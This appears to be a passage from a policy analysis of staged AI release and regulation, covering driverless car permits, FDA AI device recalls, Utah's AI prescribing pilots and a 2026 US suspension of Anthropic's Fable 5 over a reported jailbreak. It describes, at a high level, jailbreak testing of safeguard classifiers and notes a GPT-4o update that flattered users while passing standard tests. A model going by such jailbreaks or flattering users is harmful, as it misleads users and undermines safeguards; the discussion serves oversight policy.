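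Few companies have received permits to deploy driverless cars in California. According to a California State Assembly committee paper, 36 companies have permits to test with a driver, six have received permits to test without one, and three have received driverless deployment permits. The paper describes Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, as the only one that still has a deployment permit. By the committee's count, Waymo has driven 61.5 million miles since 2023, more than 1,000 times the mileage that the new rules require at each step.

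Companies need a second permit, from the state's utilities commission, to carry passengers. According to SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, the commission's permits build on the DMV's, and companies with only a pilot permit can't charge fares. SFMTA also says that under the DMV's older rules, companies had to report every crash during testing, but not when operating under a commercial deployment permit. The department therefore required less information just as the public began to ride.

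The second permit can be slow. Waymo asked the California Public Utilities Commission on January 28, 2026, for permission to expand its service area and use a new vehicle, the Ojai, which the DMV had approved. The commission agreed on August 14, 198 days later (California Public Utilities Commission, 2026). Until then Waymo could not charge for driverless rides in the Ojai, so passengers rode free, as Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026) reported. Waymo's owner, Alphabet, can afford to give away rides for a few months, but a start-up might not survive the wait.

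### The suspension of Cruise

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, had both permits by August 2023, when the utilities commission let it charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet underneath it while trying to pull over. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car was designed to pull over after one.

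No realistic amount of ordinary test driving was likely to include a pedestrian trapped under the car. The permit did not prevent the accident, but it gave the DMV the power to suspend Cruise's driverless operations, and the department did so on October 24, 22 days after the crash (Hull and Welch, 2023, *California suspends Cruise self-driving cars from operating in the state*).

The DMV's reasons included both the crash and an accusation that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had shown officials a video that stopped before the dragging. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to show all of it over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging. On both the DMV's and the law firm's accounts, officials spent part of those 22 days without understanding the most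 important fact about the crash, because the company had the footage.

Cruise recalled 950 cars that November to change how they respond after a collision. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

### Waymo's average and its freeway problem

Waymo's record is the best evidence that a driverless car can do good before it is free of faults. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, the company found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported that November. American drivers have about one injury crash every two million miles, or about 135 over that distance, so an 82% reduction from the national rate would mean about 110 fewer. If a regulator had kept Waymo off the road until its cars were perfect, human drivers would have made most of those trips.

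Waymo chose the human benchmark and supplied the mileage, which is reason for some caution about the exact percentage. But companies have to report crashes to the federal government, so outsiders can check the crash counts, and the gap is large enough that a fairly big error in the benchmark would not erase it. The evidence on deaths is much weaker, because human drivers would have had only about three fatal crashes in 270 million miles, too few for a firm comparison.

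An average can also hide a serious fault in one setting. Waymo began taking the public on freeways only in November 2025, so city streets account for most of its miles. In May 2026 it paused freeway service after trouble in construction zones. One rider, Elliot Slade, said the cars "are not ready for highways" and described one that drove through cones at a closed section and sped away from the police (SFist, 2026).

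After Waymo resumed the service, the problem came back. In November several cars entered a construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and the company then paused freeway rides nationwide. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops.

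Waymo said that the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If so, they would not appear in a count of injury crashes. California acted on near misses, which is what supporters of supervision after release want regulators to do. It could also act narrowly, because a permit covers particular roads and conditions, known as the car's operational design domain, and Waymo kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

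### Tesla's beta and the federal approach

Tesla released its driving software to the public without going through California's permit stages for autonomous vehicles. In October 2020 it gave a few customers a version of "Full Self-Driving" that it labeled a beta. It then admitted more owners based on a score of how safely they drove, and by late 2022 any buyer in North America could use it, for up to $15,000. In 2024 Tesla replaced "beta" with "supervised" in the product's name.

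Tesla's Full Self-Driving had a staged release, but Tesla decided when each stage began. The driver had to watch the road and be ready to take over, so the product legally counted as driver assistance, despite its name, and the DMV's permits did not apply. The beta label told customers that the software was unfinished, but other people on the road were not warned.

Under federal law, carmakers certify their own vehicles before release, and no federal standard tests how well software drives. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance. If the agency finds a safety defect, it can press for a recall, which for software usually means an update over the internet.

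Investigating a product after its release can take a long time. NHTSA opened an investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's basic driver-assistance system, in August 2021, after cars using it had hit parked emergency vehicles. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger reminders for drivers to pay attention. By the time NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. It immediately opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the update had crashed too.

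The federal recall of Autopilot took 28 months, while California suspended Cruise in 22 days. Cruise's failure was easier to establish because a single video showed it, whereas Autopilot investigators had to work out from hundreds of crashes what inattentive drivers had been doing. The law also mattered, because the DMV could suspend a permit it had issued, while NHTSA had to build a case against a product that was already legal to sell. Crash reports also omit how far people drive with the software on, so NHTSA could not calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

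### How AI medical devices reach patients

In the United States, software that diagnoses or treats patients can count as a medical device, which the FDA usually has to authorize before sale. There are three main routes:

| Route | Used for | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Devices similar to one already on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one |
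| De Novo classification | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | General rules and special controls can keep it reasonably safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | Scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, that it is safe and effective |

By July 2025 the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 AI devices, according to TechTarget. Nearly all AI devices go through the FDA's 510(k) process, which does not require the maker to test the product on new patients. A program that looks for strokes in brain scans might win clearance by doing about as well as an older program on scans hospitals already had on file.

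Updates were a problem for this system because a significant change to a device normally needs a new application. Makers can now submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the original application. The plan lists the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one, and their risks. The maker of the stroke program, for example, might plan to retrain it every six months and release the new version only if it finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed test set without raising more false alarms. If the FDA accepts the plan, updates that follow it need no further review. A change that gave the program a new purpose, such as finding tumors, would still need review.

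### Recalls of AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices that the FDA had cleared with the agency's recall database. Sixty of the devices, or 6.3%, had been recalled, many of them more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Wrong diagnoses or measurements accounted for 109 of these.

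The study's best-known result is that 43.4% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all 510(k) devices. Because this is a share of recalls rather than devices, a device with five recalls counts five times. Only about 3% of all the devices in the study had a recall in their first year.

Lee and colleagues also compared devices by whether the FDA's public summaries reported any clinical validation, either on existing patient data or in a new trial. Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of company, the clearance date and the medical specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. These companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies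 to launch faster. Large companies might also hear about more faults because they sell more devices.

The Department of Health and Human Services told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the figures. A later study by Ren, Fraser and colleagues (2026), *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, found a weaker link. It followed 903 AI devices, 43 of which were recalled, after a median of 458 days. At any given time, devices with no information about clinical studies were an estimated 1.39 times as likely to be recalled as those with published studies. The 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, a range that includes no difference. The abstract concludes that missing information was associated with more recalls, but these numbers are too uncertain to support that.

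Clinical validation probably reduces recalls, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, because someone has to notice a fault first. A program that misses one tumor in 50 may never be recalled if doctors assume the missed tumors were hard to see.

Tinglong Dai, the study's senior researcher, proposed that the FDA either require human studies before clearance or "give approvals that expire unless the evidence shows they actually work" (quoted in Optometry Times, 2025). An expiry date makes sense when real use is the best source of evidence. At present, a company that never runs the follow-up study can keep selling its device, whereas under this proposal it would lose its approval.

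### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is trying a version of this with AI that prescribes medicine. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular state rules for a company during a limited test. On October 5, 2026, the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its software prescribes creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. Patients upload photos of their faces, and the system chooses from preapproved treatments.

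In Utah's pilot of AI prescribing, physicians check the software's decisions less as the number of patients grows. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). In the second stage, the software prescribes on its own and physicians review its decisions daily. According to some reports, this stage ends at the 500th patient, but in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser says it covers about the next 500. After that, physicians review a weekly sample.

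If physicians found no serious error in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Another 500 cases without one would lower that limit to about 0.5%. That may be good enough for acne cream, which a patient can stop using, but it would be alarming for a drug that can kill. Nolla also says it tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand and that clinicians agreed with over 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases.

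Results from an earlier pilot are similarly hard to interpret. Doctronic's software renews existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. In the first five months, it recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two supported 97% of the renewals. The 97% figure overstates physicians' agreement with the software because it requires only one of two doctors to support a renewal. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

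In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot, which they had learned of only after it went live. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still approving every renewal. The department promised that the next phase would not begin until the software had shown "consistent safety", and said the state can change or cancel the pilot if it doesn't meet safety benchmarks. But it gave no error rate that would count as safe. California's staged rule for cars has a similar weakness, because it specifies the miles but leaves the standard of safety largely to judgment.

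It is also unclear whether Utah's permission is enough. A state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's software might be a medical device that needs FDA authorization. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) argues that Doctronic's software meets the FDA's definition of a device, and complains that companies are setting their own benchmarks and promising to study performance later.

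### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Deadlines can also rush a regulator that reviews products before release. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the FDA for faster reviews, and the agency has aimed to decide on 90% of applications by fixed deadlines. These are currently six months for priority drugs and ten for others. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

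Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Of the drugs approved near a deadline, 14% were later withdrawn from the market for safety reasons or given a new "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest, compared with 3% of the others.

The FDA could not reproduce the numbers, and one of its officials objected that it approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter conceded that the study had missed four or five warnings, but said that the FDA's records had errors too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gave the corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226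 others, which lowered the ratio from almost 5:1 to 3:1. Only 28% of the drugs were in the pre-deadline group, which seems inconsistent with the official's "vast majority", so the two sides were probably classifying approvals differently. The percentages also represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a few could noticeably change the result.

A follow-up paper, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), strengthened the finding. It showed that the deadlines affected the timing of FDA decisions. For priority drugs, the chance of approval in the sixth month of review was about eight times that in the fourth, a pattern that did not exist before the deadlines. Among 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, those approved just before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning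 and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The researchers suspect that the final stage of a review, when officials settle the label warnings and the plans to manage risks, suffers most.

The two studies share a lead researcher and many of the same drugs, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Harder cases may also take reviewers longer and so end up near the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues partly address this by comparing these drugs with ones the FDA approved after similarly long reviews before deadlines existed. They also accept that faster access to medicines could outweigh the harm. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. For AI, it is a reason to expect the worst decisions in the last days of a short review, particularly if the regulator loses money by missing the deadline.

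### What applies to general-purpose models

Permission for particular uses transfers best to AI. Just as a permit can limit a driverless car to certain roads, a regulator could allow an AI agent to read a hospital's records before allowing it to change them, or to suggest payments before making them. If the agent began to make bad payments, the regulator could withdraw its permission to make payments and leave the rest of the service running. Expiring approvals would work too, at least for models that stay on the developer's computers. Cruise's suspension also supports making honest reporting a condition of any permission, because AI developers control their logs as completely as Cruise controlled its video.

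Comparing a new product with an older one doesn't work for a general model, because it has no single use to compare. Doctors can check the stroke program against known strokes, but the same chatbot may interpret a blood test, adjust a dose and comfort a grieving patient, and doing one of these well is little evidence that it does the others well. Bressman argues that such a system resembles a clinician more than a device, and proposes licensing it through tests of competence and continued supervision. According to Bressman, the FDA had not authorized any generative AI model by April 2026.

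Plans for pre-approved updates are also harder to apply to general models. They work for the stroke program because both sides know beforehand which measures must not get worse. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, did well on the company's standard tests, so it would probably have satisfied a plan based on them. A plan for a general model could cover a few dangerous abilities and known faults, but it could not guarantee that an update was harmless in other ways. Frequent updates also make data from real use less informative. Waymo can combine years of driving data because the task stays much the same, but six months of data on one chatbot may be of little use in judging its replacement.

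Harm from chatbots is also much harder to count. Police and insurers record many car crashes whether or not the carmaker reports them, and human drivers provide a baseline. Nobody files a report when a chatbot persuades someone not to see a doctor, and it is unclear whether to compare its advice with a doctor's, a search engine's or no advice at all. Developers could at least publish how many conversations they checked and how often they found each fault, which would give regulators a rate similar to crashes per mile. Until they do, a low number of reported injuries from a chatbot may only mean that injuries are not being recorded.

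## Whether a government can review releases quickly and fairly

California's DMV and the FDA work under laws that set out what they can demand from a company and how the company can object. The US government had no such law for general-purpose AI models in 2026, but still reviewed them. In June it forced one model off the market worldwide and got another developer to delay a public launch. These two cases are the best evidence so far on whether officials can review AI releases quickly and fairly, though some of the problems arose because officials had no procedure to follow. Others could arise under any system of review.

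### Voluntary testing and the June order

CAISI began with voluntary agreements in 2024, when its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, arranged to get major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026.

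On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for early access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and choose those partners together with officials. The threshold concerns only hacking, so it would not cover a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking.

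Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorizes a licensing requirement, and section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws. These provisions are weaker than a ban, though a White House official later said that the order bars any compulsory licensing or clearance of new models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The order also creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so a developer that handed over a model for 30 days could not use the order to compel an answer when that period ended.

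OpenAI said that week that it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those other laws against Anthropic.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was available to everyone and came with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards against hacking and went only to selected defenders, most of whom already had Mythos Preview.

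Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch. The company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak. However, Anthropic's launch post disclosed that the British institute had "made progress towards one" in a brief first round of testing.

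Hours of failed attacks are weaker evidence than they sound. One outside program paid people to find flaws and produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. At the 95% confidence level, attackers of the same skill could still succeed as often as about once every 330 hours. A hundred of them working at once would put in that many hours in an afternoon. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak despite the safeguards, and it relied on monitoring to catch attackers who did.

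A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before launch and approved its release, according to Dawn. No official has confirmed the approval.

Then Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, told the government that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. On Friday, June 12, officials and Anthropic's executives argued by phone for hours. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that immediately required a license to give either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national inside it, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, three days after Fable 5 went on sale.

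### The government's reasons

Officials gave several explanations, mostly without putting their names to them:

- One told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company's jailbreak claim had alarmed the administration, that Anthropic had refused to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses.
- Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.
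- A third explanation, in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, was Anthropic's conduct. Officials said the company had not taken their request to fix the problem seriously. They also said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the model's full hacking abilities.

These reasons call for different remedies. Anthropic could fix a jailbreak but not weak government networks. Foreign spies might use any capable American model, so that worry hardly justified singling out two of them. If Anthropic was slow to answer the phone, that is a reason to trust the company less, but very little evidence that its model was dangerous.

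The two sides also disagree about what happened that Friday. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Both accounts could be roughly true, since a company that asks for evidence before withdrawing a product may look uncooperative to officials who think they have an emergency.

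### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything. It added that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

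Anthropic later ran Amazon's examples on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one example, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

Anthropic had a lot of money at stake in this comparison, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. The government has published nothing to contradict the comparison. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also wrote to Lutnick that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". On the public evidence, the reported jailbreak was minor. The claim that it opened up the model's full hacking abilities would change that judgment if true, but it comes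 from anonymous officials.

### How the suspension ended

On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic reported that CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

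The official explanation focused more on commitments than on test results. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic did not meet these commitments or circumstances changed. Lutnick also wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), but that word gives other developers little guidance on how to avoid a similar order.

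### GPT-5.6's limited launch

While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, which the company had been previewing with the government for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

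On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each of them, though OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* noted that nobody outside knew what a company had to do to qualify. OpenAI complied with the government's request but said such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users.

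The general release followed on July 9. When reporters described this as a green light from the administration, a White House official objected that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. That is legally correct, but a request is hard to decline when it comes from officials who can act against the company. OpenAI had just watched the government take its main rival's best model off the market. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's voluntary path, according to S&P Global (2026).

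| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release | In the weeks before launch | For about a month |
| Form of the intervention | Order, three days after launch | Request, before launch |
| Legal basis | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | None |
| Who had access during the restriction | Nobody | About 20 companies |
| Time until general access | 19 days | 13 days |

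### Speed and expertise

The US government was fast. Neither of these delays lasted three weeks, while people who oppose review often predict many months. Officials stopped Fable 5 within three days of its launch, much sooner than most regulators have acted on cars or chatbots.

Some of that speed came from leaving out steps. Kessler testified that no other department had to approve the letter to Anthropic, because the rules for such letters, unlike those for export licenses, don't require formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Those departments might have asked whether the order was legal, and why it covered every foreigner when the worry was military intelligence in a few countries. Export control experts told Reuters that people normally use AI models by remote access, which the export rules don't control.

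Two reviews in one month are also too few to show how the government would cope with a steady flow. Suppose five developers each submitted four covered models a year. With 20 reviews of 30 days each, one or two would always be under way. If CAISI spent its entire $15 million budget on them, it would have $750,000 for each and nothing left for research. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News, puts CAISI's current funding lower, at $10 million a year. The think tank IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do the work assigned to it in the administration's own AI plan. Kessler's bureau already has $122 million for enforcement and has asked for $301 million. The bureau has many other things to enforce, but the government is spending far more on stopping exports than on finding out which models are dangerous.

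CAISI has experts, but accounts differ on whether anyone listened to them in the Fable 5 case. Kessler said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. But Sexton, whose memo for Third Way argues for compulsory vetting, says that the officials who received the jailbreak report had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations, and that the order did not follow from any systematic finding that Fable 5 was riskier than other models. If CAISI did assess the jailbreak before June 12, the government could settle the matter by publishing the assessment's date and conclusion. An obvious first step would have been to try Amazon's prompts on a few other models, which takes only hours.

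CAISI has also struggled to keep a leader. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been filling in.

### Equal treatment

Sexton's main complaint is inconsistency. GPT-5.5 was already on sale and had similar capabilities to Fable 5, but Sexton doubts that officials would have issued the same order after a call about a jailbreak of GPT-5.5. The evidence cited for the similarity is a comparison of the two models' coding, which isn't quite the same as hacking.

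The universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that the British institute found that spring is a stronger comparison. OpenAI released the model before the institute could confirm the fix, and the US government issued no order. Two months later, the government forced Fable 5 offline worldwide over a jailbreak that, as far as the public can tell, was much narrower. Officials might justify the difference on the grounds that Fable 5's underlying model was better at hacking and that OpenAI had responded to the British finding before launch, but none has done so in public.

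Anthropic's history with the administration makes the difference look worse. Earlier in the year, the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government put it on a national security blacklist. Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick what "principled distinctions, if any" his department was drawing between models, as Duncan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*. One of the four was Jay Obernolte, a sponsor of the FRONTIER bill.

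The evidence doesn't prove that officials were punishing Anthropic. They restricted OpenAI two weeks later, and OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with them. They had also considered export controls earlier, when Anthropic gave a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos, and dropped the idea after Anthropic withdrew that access. This suggests they really were worried about foreign users. Still, without a written standard for how companies should be treated, a company can't easily show that it was treated unequally.

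### The unpublished framework

The framework that Trump's order called for could have supplied those rules. In early July, officials and the leading developers were negotiating how long reviews should last and which models should count as frontier models, according to a Financial Times report cited in 赵's *白宫加速制定AI模型发布标准，前沿模型发布受限将成常态？*. Two days after the August 1 deadline, a White House official confirmed that the administration had met it but gave no details of the framework's contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

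The administration then showed the framework only to selected companies. In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that the preview generally left out smaller companies and developers of open models. A start-up could therefore unknowingly cross a threshold that its largest competitors had helped to negotiate. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

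Part of the review should probably stay classified. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers would learn which abilities the agency worries about. Publishing the length of a review, the rules for choosing trusted partners, or the name of the official who decides wouldn't create these risks. Drug companies, for example, know the FDA's deadlines without knowing what its reviewers will conclude.

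CAISI has also become less open. It stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies.

### Who the testers answer to

In the autumn the administration renamed the center, now abbreviated CAISSI, and moved it closer to the White House. An official told The Information that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.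 On November 8 the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Kratsios and Cairncross run the two offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and Cairncross also took part in the June 12 calls with Anthropic. The officials who press developers to hold back models would therefore supervise the people who test those models. If the White House wanted to restrict a company it disliked, or wave through one it liked, a tester whose results didn't support that decision would have to report them to officials who had already made up their minds. Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry mostly that the center will soften its findings to please the industry.

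Others see an advantage in the move because it could bring the center more attention and money. It could also fix a problem from June, when the officials who acted against Fable 5 seem to have had little contact with the people who had tested it. The center does not currently publish its results. Publishing them would make it much harder for officials to overrule the center quietly, so whether the move's benefits are worth the loss of distance depends partly on whether the center starts to publish.

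Amazon, which supplied the tip, wasn't independent either. It had invested in Anthropic, but it also sells its own AI models. Regulators routinely accept tips from interested companies, and Amazon's researchers may have been right to report what they found. But someone with no stake in the result needs to check such a tip before it leads to an order.

### Britain's institute

Britain's AI Security Institute tests many of the same models but has no power to block any of them. According to Associated Press figures, its budget is roughly $80 million, about eight times that of its American counterpart. It depends on developers for access and publishes much of what it finds.

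This arrangement avoids several of the American problems. The institute can't take a product off the market, so a government that disliked a company would gain little by interfering with the tests. A developer also risks less by showing the institute an unfinished model. Even without that power, the institute has influenced products. OpenAI revised GPT-5.5's safeguards because of a jailbreak the institute found.

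But developers decide whether the institute gets a model before release, for how long, and whether to wait for its results. The institute made progress toward a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and a longer test was the natural next step, but Anthropic disclosed the finding and launched anyway. If the institute had been able to demand two more weeks, it might have learned whether the safeguards would hold. A few days after the launch, the Americans stopped the model over a result that seems to have been less worrying than the British one.

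The institute's access also depends on the US government. The June 12 order covered every foreign national, which by its wording included the British government's testers, so it shut out some of the people best placed to check whether the jailbreak was serious. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, complained that researchers had been studying the model and hospitals had been piloting it when a foreign government switched it off. The US government has also reportedly asked developers to let American testers see new models before the British institute does. Testing in sequence would either lengthen the wait or cut the second tester's already short time. Conner lists as an open question whether the secret framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments at all. If it does, there will be fewer independent checks on American models at a time when CAISI has stopped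 publishing its own.

### What a statute could fix

Several failures of June 2026 came from the government acting without a law written for the purpose. The clearest example is that the order was too broad. Export controls work by nationality, so officials could forbid Anthropic to serve foreigners but had no obvious way to order a change to the safeguards. Fable 5 was already passing suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, so a regulator with suitable powers could have told Anthropic to pass on all requests related to hacking until it had dealt with Amazon's finding. This would have barely affected people using the model for chemistry homework or legal research.

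A statute could also require officials to give written reasons, show the developer their evidence and hear its side. The FRONTIER bill would require most of this for emergency orders. These steps need not take long. A hearing in the first week could have tested Anthropic's evidence comparing its model with others, and might have ended the suspension sooner.

Other difficulties would remain under any law. Amazon's call would still have come on short notice, and an official would still have had to choose between leaving a possibly dangerous model on sale and taking a useful one away from millions of people. No developer or government has an agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed one with four parts:

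1. how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
2. how many kinds of attack it helps with
3. how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack
4. how easily other people could discover it

Amazon's technique scores very low on the first part and low on the second by Anthropic's account, although asking a model to fix some code is about as easy as a technique can be. By the officials' account, it scores high on both. A competent laboratory could settle this factual dispute, so CAISI's budget matters more than the wording of a statute, because testers without enough money could not apply even an excellent law.

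The law can only partly prevent political interference. Congress could make it harder by giving the center's director a fixed term, requiring the center to publish its findings, and keeping its staff out of the White House. But someone has to make the final decision, and the FRONTIER bill assigns it to the Secretary of Commerce, who signed the letter to Anthropic. Having to defend an order in court would probably make a secretary more careful with the evidence, but the law could not stop a secretary from looking for evidence more readily against some companies than others.

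## When a review is worth the delay and what should set it off

Holding back an AI system causes losses even if officials act quickly and fairly. While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic lost sales and its customers lost a tool they had just started to use. A review before release is worth the delay only if it prevents harm that a later withdrawal would come too late to stop, and enough of it to outweigh such losses.

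### A cost-benefit test

A review before release pays when

*p* × *d* × (1 − *r*) × *H* > benefit lost to delay + cost of review

Here *p* is the chance that the system still has a serious fault after the developer's tests, and *d* is the chance that the review finds it. *H* is the harm the fault would do if the system stayed on sale, and *r* is the share of that harm that withdrawing the system after release would prevent. The formula assumes that the developer fixes any fault the review finds.

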